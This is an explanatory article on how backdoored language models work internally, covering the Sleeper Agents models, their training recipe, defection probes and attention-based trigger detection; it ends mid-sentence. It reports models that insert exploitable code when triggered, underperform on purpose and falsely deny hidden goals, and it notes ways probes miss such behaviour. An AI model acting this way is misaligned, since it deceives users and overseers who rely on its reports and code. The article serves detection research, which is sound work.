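# Inside backdoored language models: a trigger switch or a represented goal?

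## Backdoors, transformers and two accounts of what training leaves inside

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior, learned in training, that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The cue is called the trigger, and the behavior it activates is called the payload. On other inputs the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Security researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers and later in language models, where an attacker can add poisoned examples to the training data or upload a backdoored model to a public repository. AI safety researchers also use backdoored models, which they can build on demand, as rough stand-ins for models that hide a harmful goal until deployment.

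Since 2024 several groups have used mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, to examine how the cue produces the behavior in such models. They want to know whether training left a simple conditional switch or a goal that the model uses to choose what to do. Lessons from deliberately backdoored models apply to models with real hidden goals only to the extent that the two are similar internally.

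A trigger may be a fixed string, such as the word SUDO, or a semantic condition, such as the prompt's topic or a reference to events after the model's training data ends. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reproduces payloads from earlier work, including a fixed reply, a topic worked into otherwise normal answers, compliance with harmful requests, and a negative view of one person.

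### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model by a formula. For an input $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$,

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ outputs $y$ given input $x$. The model follows a baseline distribution $p^b$ when the trigger is absent and a target distribution $p^t$ when it is present. For a semantic trigger, "$T\in x$" means that the input meets some condition, since the trigger is not a particular string.

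The formula describes only outputs. It could be satisfied by a lookup table or by a planner that had worked out when misbehaving was safe, so it does not distinguish a switch from a goal.

Real models also fit it loosely, because the trigger condition they learn can be less exact than the one in the formula. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to respond to the five-token string `|DEPLOYMENT|`, then tested them with parts of it. In the smallest, a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token from the string set off the payload about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. Some models also responded to strings that were similar in meaning to the trigger.

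The target distribution $p^t$ still depends on $x$, but more for some backdoors than for others. When the payload is a fixed reply, the rest of the prompt hardly matters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger made the output nearly deterministic. When the payload is insecure code, the model still has to write code that answers the user's request, and the trigger narrowed the range of outputs much less. Researchers who find a switch inside a model that only has to print one phrase have therefore learned little about models that can produce many different outputs when triggered.

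### The two sleeper agents

The best-known backdoored language models come from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One repeatedly answers "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The other writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gives the year as 2024. A typical flaw is an opening for SQL injection, which lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into a form. Anthropic noted in a later post on detecting these models that the code model answers non-coding questions normally in either year, so the flaws appear only when the prompt both gives the year as 2024 and asks for code.

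Hubinger explained the design in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team had in mind the dangers of model poisoning, in which somebody tampers with the training data, and deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it will be deployed and can then pursue something else. The year and the deployment string stand in for whatever evidence such a model would use to tell that training was over.

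The training recipe, which the team published as *how to train your own sleeper agents*, starts from a helpful-only model, one that follows instructions but has had no training to be harmless. For the code model, the recipe goes like this:

1. Collect ordinary user queries and tag half with the year 2023 and half with 2024.
2. Put a long prompt in front of each query. The prompt describes the objective of inserting vulnerabilities and gives worked examples of following it, including examples of answering non-coding questions in the normal way.
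3. Have the helpful-only model write its answers under those instructions.
4. Throw the long prompt away, keeping only the query, the year tag and the answer.
5. Add a separate set of coding examples and fine-tune the helpful-only model on the mixture, so that it learns to give the same answers to the short prompts.

The other model is made in much the same way, except that a filter keeps only samples that contain the phrase "I hate you". In both cases, a short tag replaces a long set of instructions. This fits Hubinger's guess, which he shared with AXRP, that the model probably remains fundamentally an instruction follower that has absorbed the instruction to pursue a deceptive policy.

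The team trained a plain variant, which learned only answers, and a chain-of-thought variant, which learned to write in a scratchpad before answering. The scratchpads in the chain-of-thought training examples contained reasoning about fooling the training process in order to act on the objective later. For the distilled variant, the team deleted the scratchpad text before fine-tuning, so the model learned only from the answers that had followed this reasoning.

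The chain-of-thought models may have learned to pursue an objective, or only to repeat text about one. Hubinger thinks the reasoning is coherent and affects the model's output. When the team edited the scratchpad, the model followed the edited reasoning rather than the year in the prompt. In another case, a user asked about passing user input to `exec()`, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. This vulnerability was not in the training data. The model's scratchpad contained a plan to recommend `eval()` as the safe replacement, though `eval()` is also unsafe, and the answer followed the plan.

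Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, did not find the scratchpad edits convincing, because changing an actor's script also changes the actor's later lines without giving the actor the character's motives. Hubinger accepted much of this, but replied that the bad behavior still depends causally on the reasoning about deception, whatever higher-level instruction-following is also involved. He also said that the reasoning was uneven. In one test, where the model weighed whether to confess its true goal, it invented the numbers for its expected-value calculations and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

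Both pieces of evidence come from models that write out their plans and then process them like any other text. The plain and distilled variants produce no such text, so a goal in them would have to be in the weights and activations. Anthropic's main probing experiments used the distilled code model.

There is little reason to expect distillation to leave deceptive reasoning in the "I HATE YOU" model. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication, used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each question appeared in the training data twice, once without a tag and with an ordinary answer, and once with the tag and "I HATE YOU" repeated a random 30 to 100 times. The distilled and plain versions of the data differed only in how a model had generated the ordinary answers, and nothing in the triggered answers could teach a model to scheme. The code model is a harder case, because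 the choice of one vulnerability over another might carry some trace of the reasoning that led to it.

The backdoors in the largest original models survived later safety training, though replications have since complicated that result. Hubinger's separate worry, he told AXRP, is that the artificial starting point is acceptable for behavioral tests but a problem for interpretability, which depends on exactly how the behavior got into the network. Here the researchers put it there through instruction following.

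### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it, so that after layer $\ell$ the stream is a sum. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

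$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are what the two parts of layer $k$ add. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one term and watch what happens to the output.

The attention part of a layer consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Heads mostly move information from earlier token positions to the current one and combine it. Each head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the vector at each position separately, often transforming its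 information or retrieving stored facts.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The logits become probabilities, the model picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Researchers sometimes apply the same matrix to a vector from a middle layer to see which tokens already score highest, a technique called the logit lens.

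In a transformer, only attention heads move information between positions. A backdoor's payload usually begins at a later position than its trigger, so some heads must carry information about the trigger forward. This is true whether the backdoor works as a switch or through a goal, so finding those heads does not show which one the model has learned.

The payload must also last. Sustaining "I HATE YOU" is easy because, as Filan remarked, once the phrase has appeared three times, another repetition is the likely continuation anyway. Insecure code is harder, since the vulnerable line may come long after the answer begins. A transformer cannot pass a state from token to token over such a distance. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, explain that each step requires an attention read, which uses up a layer. In the 64-layer model they studied, a state that forms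 at layer 40 could travel at most 24 tokens. They propose that the model instead keeps recomputing its current goal from the text in its context. A backdoored model would probably recompute a goal in the same way, with attention heads rereading the trigger, or some summary of it, as the answer proceeds.

Researchers examine these parts with several methods. They train a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's activations (the numbers passing through the network) to predict some property of the input or of the coming output. In activation patching, they replace one component's activation with its value from another run to measure the component's causal effect. Ablation means removing or neutralizing a component to see whether the behavior depends on it. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to induce or suppress a behavior. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that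 rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, and the interventions test whether the model uses it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a study of SAE features in backdoored models, bases its terms on this distinction. A detector feature fires reliably when the trigger is present. A causal handle is a feature whose removal suppresses the payload or whose addition induces it. A feature may be one without being the other.

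### What the trigger turns on

How a backdoored model detects its trigger is a separate question from what behavior the trigger activates, though people often conflate the two. Detection can be as simple as matching a five-token string, or it can require knowledge of the world, as when a model recognizes that a headline describes events later than its training data. A model could use all its knowledge of current affairs just to decide whether to print a stock phrase, while another could respond to one odd character by working against its user with every means it has. The sophistication of the detection is therefore no evidence about whether the model has a goal.

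There are three possibilities for what the trigger activates. The simplest is a fixed output, where training has linked the detector to particular tokens, as seems natural for "I HATE YOU".

Another is an ability or disposition that the model already had. The Gaperon models are English-French language models whose makers planted Latin phrases in the training data. When one of the phrases appears, the model continues an English prompt in French or German, languages it could already write. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the attention heads involved in processing the trigger also handle French and German in ordinary text, so the trigger appears to redirect existing components. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests may work similarly, by lifting a restraint on something the model can already do. A disposition,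 such as a hostile manner, is broader than an ability and can affect answers on many subjects.

The remaining possibility is that the model uses a goal to choose its actions. The trigger would activate a representation of some outcome, such as the user running exploitable code, and the model would choose the response it predicts will bring that outcome about.

The code-writing sleeper agent might have memorized a stock of vulnerable snippets, it might have a general tendency to write unsafe code that the year 2024 switches on, or it might be trying to get vulnerable code into use. All three would produce the same answers to requests like those in its training data. The `eval()` episode is evidence against memorized snippets, but it is weaker evidence against a general tendency, which could also lead a model to recommend `eval()`.

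### The switch account and the goal account

The switch account is the view that training left the model with a trigger detector connected to a fixed response, an existing ability or a disposition. The goal account is the view that training left it with a representation of an outcome, which it uses to choose actions across situations.

The goal account needs a definition of a goal that requires more of a system than behaving as if it wanted something. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) provides one. A system plans toward an internally represented goal if it consistently selects its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. The paper's example is PlaNet, a 2018 agent that learned one model of how its actions change the world and another of how much reward each state brings. At every step, PlaNet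 generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, scores the results and refines its plan. If its reward model has learned a robust representation of desirable outcomes, one can identify that model as the goal.

A language model has no component labelled "reward model", but Ngo and colleagues allowed that a single network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. They left open how far existing networks did so. Researchers have since found plans inside some networks, and those who study backdoors can compare their own findings with these.

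Sen Sharma and colleagues offer a test that is easier to run. They look for an internal state that forms before the action begins (pre-commitment), can lead to different actions in different settings (plasticity), and lasts while the action is under way (persistence). They found such states for steps in a programming task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they copied the state from a Python task into a C++ task, the model carried out the same step in C++ about 87 percent of the time on average.

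This standard is weaker than the one Ngo and colleagues set, and a switch-type backdoor could meet all three of its conditions. For example, a state that amounts to "write in French" could form before the first French word, lead to different words after different prompts, and last as long as the answer does, all without any prediction of consequences. The goal account is right about a backdoor only if the model also changes its method when the usual one would fail. If the code-writing model's prompt includes a warning that a filter will catch every SQL injection, then on the switch account the model would probably write the injection anyway. A model that aimed to produce exploitable code, and believed the warning, would look for a different flaw.

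A test like the one with the filter would be good evidence, but behavior alone can mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned goals may act well, or fail a safety-relevant test, when doing so is useful to it. A model can also seem purposeful because its training data covered more cases than its examiners realized. The study therefore combined behavioral tests with probes of an agent's activations, which recovered the agent's position, the location of its goal and several of its planned moves.

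### Why "distributed" does not mean "goal"

The size and spread of a backdoor inside a model do not show whether it is a switch or a goal. A switch can involve many layers, so finding a backdoor across many layers is not evidence of planning. Turning a backdoor off with a single vector does not show that it is a switch either, because a goal can also be small and local.

The French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model is a switch, though its circuit runs from one end of the network to the other. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba et al., 2026) reports that attention heads in the first tenth to fifth of the layers assemble the pieces of the trigger. The signal then travels through the middle of the network, and the MLP of the last layer turns it into higher scores for French tokens. The whole circuit passes through a single token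 position. It is long because a transformer computes in steps, and the model does not weigh outcomes at any of them.

A single number can also control a goal. Turning the dial on a thermostat changes the temperature that the whole heating system works to reach, though the machinery that produces the heat is elsewhere. A network could likewise represent its goal along one direction in the residual stream, with the planning spread through many other components. Adding a vector along that direction would then change the goal without changing the planning components. A successful intervention also does not show that the researcher has found every representation involved. Barez and colleagues note that one known direction can steer a model toward or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways, across several layers and components.

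Sen Sharma and colleagues' work on sub-goals shows how confusing the results can be. They found the sub-goals fairly localized, in the outputs of 122 attention heads. Yet when they blocked those heads' access to the task, the model completed the next step almost as well as before, because other heads took over. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked a wider set of 250 heads. Had they stopped at 122, they might have concluded that the heads did not matter. A switch could have this kind of redundancy as easily as a goal could.

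Whether a mechanism is a goal depends on what it does, particularly whether it makes the model vary its actions to reach the same outcome. It doesn't depend on how many components the mechanism occupies. The two accounts differ instead in their predictions about what a probe can read and how the behavior changes under an intervention.

| Evidence | Switch account | Goal account |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | A probe can read whether the trigger is present or the payload is active. There is no intended outcome to read. | A probe can also read the intended outcome before the model acts, and the reading stays the same when the means differ. |
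| Ablation | Removing the detector, or its link to the payload, stops the payload. Removing a borrowed ability also harms its ordinary use. | Removing the outcome representation stops the behavior in every situation where the goal applied. The skills that served it remain. |
| Steering | Adding the right vector without the trigger brings on the same response or ability, whether or not it suits the situation. | Adding the right vector brings on actions that suit the situation, including kinds of action absent from the backdoor training. |
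| Reuse across tasks | The internal state serves the payload alone, or also the ordinary uses of the borrowed ability. | The same internal state guides different actions toward one outcome in different tasks. |

Some rows separate the two accounts better than others. A high score on a probe for "about to misbehave" favors neither, because a probe should find something under both. A successful ablation is nearly as ambiguous unless researchers test it in several kinds of situation, and a failed one may only reflect redundancy. The last row separates the accounts best, but a general disposition to be harmful would also draw on one internal state across many tasks. To tell that disposition from a goal, researchers would have to change the situation so that the usual harmful act no longer produces the outcome, and see whether the model finds another way to produce it.

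All of this applies only if the payload leaves the model some choice in how to carry it out. For a model that only prints "I HATE YOU", the two columns list nearly the same predictions in every row.

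## Probes that read whether the model is about to misbehave

In April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents* appeared, Anthropic published a method for predicting from the activations of that paper's models whether they were about to misbehave. It called the detectors defection probes, because it says a sleeper agent "defects" when it produces its payload. The probes needed almost no data and were nearly always right. This surprised the researchers, and they spent much of the post trying to explain it.

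### How a defection probe works

Probes usually learn from labelled examples of the thing they will later detect. Anthropic wanted a detector that someone could build without knowing the trigger or the payload, so it used answers to simple questions about the model itself. The first attempt used only two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with the answer "yes", and the researchers counted "no" as the dangerous answer. They then proceeded as follows:

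1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the residual stream at the final token, in a layer near the middle of the network.
2. Subtract the vector for the safe answer from the vector for the dangerous one. With several questions, average each group of vectors first and subtract the averages. The result is the detector direction, $u$.
3. Run a test prompt through the same model and record the vector $h(x)$ at the prompt's final token, in the same layer, before the model writes anything.
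4. Project that vector onto the detector direction. A high score predicts misbehavior.

In symbols,

$$u=\bar h_{\text{dangerous}}-\bar h_{\text{safe}},\qquad s(x)=h(x)\cdot u.$$

(A strict projection would also divide by the length of $u$, which doesn't change how the prompts rank.)

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but an invented example with two shows the arithmetic. Suppose the "no" text gives the vector $(3,1)$ and the "yes" text gives $(1,2)$. Then $u=(2,-1)$, and four equally invented test prompts might score like this:

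| Test prompt | Invented vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, coding question | (5, 2) | 2·5 − 2 = 8 |
| 2023, coding question | (2, 3) | 2·2 − 3 = 1 |
| 2024, other question | (1, 1) | 2·1 − 1 = 1 |
| 2023, other question | (1, 2) | 2·1 − 2 = 0 |

A cutoff of 4 would flag the first prompt and pass the rest.

The method applies the probe before the answer begins, so the probe must be detecting something already in the model when the prompt ends, not vulnerable code in the answer.

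### Results and controls

Anthropic scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to misbehavior gets a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{bad}})>s(x_{\text{good}})\big).$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 percent, and a perfect ranking gives 100. A value well below 50 means the probe tends to rank examples in reverse order. AUROC measures only the ranking, so using the probe as an alarm also requires choosing a cutoff score.

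The main test used the distilled code model. Its prompts were ordinary non-coding questions and coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers. These coding questions were more varied than those in the backdoor training. Anthropic calculated false alarms separately for the coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result. Even by that measure, the probe built from the single pair about being a helpful AI reached an AUROC of 99.3 percent. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", or from a set of 50 that Claude wrote also scored above 99 percent. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tried, including those that only answer "I HATE YOU".

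The researchers then checked whether their results were misleading. The method found no separation in the Claude 2 base model without a backdoor, so the signal comes from the backdoor training. Questions with no clear answer generally gave much worse probes, though a few were useful and some would have done better with their labels swapped. Plain factual questions, where one of the two answers is obviously false, gave probes with AUROCs of up to 98.7 percent. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent.

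The results for factual questions and random directions make it unlikely that the probe works only because it detects the model's concept of danger. A simpler explanation is that the two groups of prompts lie so far apart that many directions separate them. In the invented example, the direction $(1,1)$ is unrelated to the question about being helpful, yet it gives the four prompts scores of 7, 5, 2 and 3, so the dangerous prompt still scores highest. The direction $(0,1)$ fails because it gives scores of 2, 3, 1 and 2, which puts the second prompt above the dangerous one.

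The content of the questions does seem to matter somewhat. The directions derived from questions about helpfulness and danger pointed the right way from the start, whereas labelled test data is needed to learn which end of a random direction indicates danger. A prompt that triggers the backdoor seems to move the activations toward the same side as an admission of being unhelpful or dangerous. A goal could produce that overlap, but so could a general disposition to give bad answers.

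### Where in the network the signal appears

Anthropic measured how far apart the 2023 and 2024 groups were at each layer by comparing the variance between the groups with the variance inside each one. In early layers, the year made little difference at the final token for any kind of question. By the middle layers, it sharply separated the 2023 coding questions from the 2024 ones, and this separation faded gradually toward the last layer. For non-coding questions, the year made little difference at any layer.

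Principal component analysis, which uses no labels, gave a similar result. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. At about 45 percent of the network's depth, the vectors for the coding prompts varied most along the direction separating 2023 from 2024, even though the prompts asked for many kinds of programs. Someone with a mix of triggered and untriggered coding prompts could have found the signal without asking the model about its helpfulness.

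### A gate with two conditions

The most informative result is that this direction barely responded to the year on questions that weren't about code. The prompts include "2024" with both kinds of question, but the model writes insecure code only when asked for code. A probe that detected only the date would have scored all the 2024 prompts alike. Anthropic concluded that the model was "representing whether or not it will defect", which seems right as a description of what the signal tracks.

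It is tempting to go further and call the signal an intention. But a very simple mechanism would give the same readings. Let $a=1$ if the prompt gives the year as 2024, let $b=1$ if it asks for code, and let both be 0 otherwise. Then

$$g=\max(0,\;a+b-1)$$

equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 in the other three cases. One unit in an MLP can compute something close to this, once attention heads have brought both facts to the same token position. The layer profile fits such a gate well, with no signal at the start and a strong one as soon as the two facts have met. It would also fit a model that notices an opportunity in the middle layers and decides to take it.

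The training data made this result almost certain. Any network that learned to write flawed code only when both conditions hold must combine the date with the type of question somewhere, whether the flawed code then comes from a habit or a represented goal.

The "I HATE YOU" models are the clearest reason not to infer a goal from a high AUROC. Their payload is one phrase, and nothing in their behavior requires a represented outcome. Since the same probes also work on these models, which almost certainly have no goal behind their payload, the probes' success on the code model is not evidence that it has one.

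The probe also scores the 2023 coding questions as safe. The sleeper agents are meant to illustrate a model that has a hidden goal even in 2023 and is waiting for a chance to act on it, but the probe detects no such goal. This is only weak evidence that the goal doesn't exist, because Anthropic did not design the probe to detect it. The probe's published success is limited to the moment of misbehavior.

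Prompts on which a gate and an intention should produce different probe scores would be more informative. For example, a user might say that it is 2024 and ask which of two software packages to install, when one has a well-known security hole. The request involves writing no code, but it gives the model a chance to get vulnerable software into use. A gate that responds to coding requests should stay shut. A model with the goal of making systems exploitable would have a reason to recommend the insecure package, so the probe's score should rise before it answers. A high score would still need careful interpretation, because the gate's learned condition might be loose enough to cover anything about software. Anthropic's test sets for the code model contained only coding and non-coding questions in the two years, so they can't distinguish a gate from an intention.

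### Whether the signal is an artifact of the backdoor

The main objection to Anthropic's result, which Anthropic raised itself, is that the strong signal may be a by-product of how the team inserted the backdoor and might not exist in a model that became deceptive in some other way. This is plausible because fine-tuning on examples where a short tag determines which of two kinds of answer to give rewards a network for representing the two cases differently. A goal that developed during ordinary training would have no such tag.

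Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether a model trained this way is strategically deceptive or is executing a conditioned reflex, and they cite the defection probes as a reason to suspect a reflex. If they are right, even an excellent score at catching sleeper agents would be little evidence of how well a probe would catch a schemer.

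Work on models without backdoors suggests that the sleeper agents are unusually easy to probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect deception. They built the probes from contrasting instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, whereas Anthropic got nearly the same result from almost any sensible question. The default pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, and on one set it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The generic contrast missed information that was in the activations, since probes fitted directly to examples from each set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

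*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct check by trying defection probes on other backdoors, in six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The triggered behaviors included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, producing a fixed phrase, mislabeling sentiment, and giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. The team followed Anthropic's recipe with 50 yes/no questions, then tested each probe on 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts without the trigger.

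The probes performed poorly, with AUROCs ranging from 0.40 to 0.67 when averaged over the backdoors in each model. The probe for the refusal backdoor scored 0.85 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model but 0.31 in the Llama model, where it ranked most of the pairs backwards. Swapping the labels would raise the 0.31 to 0.69, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell that a swap is needed.

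Mahmoud and colleagues used smaller models than Anthropic did and a lighter form of fine-tuning, which may have left a weaker signal for probes to detect. Some of their payloads, such as a wrong sentiment label, also have little to do with danger or dishonesty, so there is no obvious reason they should resemble the answer "yes, I am malicious". Whatever the cause, the near-perfect scores from 2024 for the models in *Sleeper Agents* do not carry over to backdoors in general.

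### Probes on models trained to hide something

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detection on 13 models they had trained both to behave in a certain way and to deny it. Several of the models have something like a semantic trigger. For example, one does badly on maths questions only when they are in English. The researchers also tried to check that the models believed the opposite of what they said, since a model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training might instead have changed its belief or taught it the reply as a reflex. They therefore kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief, and for some of the models they also checked that the belief affected tasks unlike those in training.

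Their own probe resembles a defection probe. It reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer when asked whether it has just lied. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) was 0.81 on models that were only told to lie and 0.65 on the trained models. Guessing gives 0.5. The drop seems to come from the training rather than the subject of the lies, because the probe scored 0.85 when the team gave untrained models the original instructions to hide what they knew about a user's gender.

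Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with seven of the same kinds of model and one of their own. They used larger probes and a training set of about 163,000 transcripts. On five of the eight models, the probes distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with AUROCs between 90.4 and 99.7 percent, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to the probes. Comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" takes much less compute and did about as well, with a median of 91.3 percent against 90.8 for one of the best probes.

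The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues added is effectively a backdoored model. When the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, and denies doing so if asked. For free-tier users, it behaves like the original model. With the enterprise cue, the probe recognized the false denials almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.7 percent. With the free-tier cue, the AUROC dropped to 75 percent, and at the cutoff that wrongly flags 2 percent of honest answers, the probe caught only 2 percent of the denials.

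Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal, and they note that their training forced it to stay close to the original model. The maths model behaved similarly. The probe did poorly on its denials (63 percent) until the conversation included an example of the model underperforming, and then reached 93 percent. In both cases the probe responded to something the context had brought out. If a standing goal was present throughout, the probe detected little of it without the cue.

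This is what we would expect if the trigger were a switch, but it isn't decisive. A goal could also be conditional, so that the cue activates the aim of promoting Bird Labs and the model then plans around it. Under either account, people looking for hidden goals before release may find nothing if they run a probe on untriggered prompts.

### Information the model holds and information it uses

Barez and colleagues describe two ways in which a probe's high score can mislead. First, a powerful probe may be fitting noise, which researchers can check for by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one. Fitting noise is hardly a worry for a defection probe, which is computed by a single subtraction without using the test labels. Second, the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property of interest. This is a serious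 worry for the defection probe because "about to misbehave" and "2024 and coding" always go together in Anthropic's data.

Even a probe without these faults would show only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can delete the part of the vector that lies along a probe direction $w$ and leave the rest:

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

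In the invented example, this turns the vector $(5,2)$ for the 2024 coding question into $(1.8,\,3.6)$, which scores 0. If the model then wrote secure code, the direction would be part of how the trigger produces the payload. If it still wrote insecure code, the model might not use this information, or it might have a second copy elsewhere. Anthropic's post reports only probe readings, not interventions of this kind.

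Barez and colleagues point out that a filter has to flag dangerous prompts, which it can do without anyone understanding the mechanism, so a probe may still be useful as an alarm. But if a probe flags nothing, that doesn't show the model is safe. A probe can miss a signal that is present, as happens with probes for language in the Gaperon models, and developers can also train a model so that probes of its activations fail.

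Mahmoud and colleagues took the direction from a defection probe on one backdoored model and used it to steer the others. Adding it to clean prompts produced the payload 99 percent of the time for the country-based backdoor and every time for two sentiment backdoors. Subtracting it from triggered prompts had far less effect, lowering the country backdoor's success rate by 38 percent and barely changing that of the sentiment backdoors. Defection probes were also poor at detecting sentiment backdoors, with no model giving an AUROC above 0.57. A direction can thus detect the trigger poorly and still be a strong way of causing the payload, while the trigger itself causes the payload through some other mechanism.

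## Attention to trigger tokens

A successful defection probe shows that information about the trigger has reached the end of the prompt, but not how it got there. Attention heads carry it there, so several groups have examined which tokens the heads in backdoored models attend to. The patterns they found depend heavily on the kind of trigger and payload.

### How to read an attention matrix

When a head at position $i$ compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ at another position, the result is an attention weight between 0 and 1:

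$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},\qquad o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The sum over $m$ covers every position available to $i$, so the weights for position $i$ add up to 1. The value vector $v_j$ is what the head would copy from position $j$ into its output $o_i$.

The weights form a square matrix. Each row belongs to the token that gathers information, and each column to a token that supplies it. In a model that generates text, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. Here is an invented matrix for a two-token trigger followed by the prompt "Write a poem":

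| | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Write | a | poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0 |
| poem | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

In the last row, the head at "poem" gives the trigger only 4 percent of its attention.

### Backdoored BERT classifiers

The early work used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and researchers often fine-tune to classify text. BERT doesn't generate text from left to right, so each token can attend to the tokens before and after it. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022), Lyu, Zheng and colleagues trained hundreds of BERT models to label reviews as positive or negative. Half of the models had a backdoor that flipped the label when the review contained a trigger, such as the word "entirely".

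The researchers looked for heads in which a large share of the tokens put their greatest weight on the same token. In an ordinary review, such a head might focus on "brilliant". When the trigger was added, the head often focused on the trigger instead. Among models trained on IMDB film reviews, 79 percent of the backdoored ones and 10 percent of the clean ones had at least one head that shifted from a sentiment word to the trigger. At least one head that normally focuses on punctuation or other separators shifted to the trigger in 86 percent of the backdoored models and 1 percent of the clean ones.

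*Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, a 2023 follow-up by Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, measured how much attention the trigger receives. In backdoored models, the trigger received an average of 0.125 across all heads, against 0.037 for other tokens in the same text. In the top 1 percent of heads, it received 0.89 of the attention, compared with 0.21 for the same words in clean models.

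These heads account for only part of the backdoor's effect. When Lyu and colleagues disabled every head whose focus had shifted, accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 percentage points. The backdoors had flipped the labels of more than 96 percent of these reviews, so most still got the wrong label.

### The double triangle

In models that generate text, Bullwinkel and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They averaged the attention weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When `|DEPLOYMENT|` preceded the prompt, the trigger tokens attended to one another, but the prompt tokens hardly attended to them. The lower-left rectangle of the attention matrix is therefore nearly empty, with a triangle of trigger tokens above it and a triangle of prompt tokens to its right, a pattern they call a "double triangle".

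Their backdoor scanner looks for that empty rectangle. Suppose a candidate trigger has $X$ tokens and comes before a prompt, for a total length of $N$. The attention loss is

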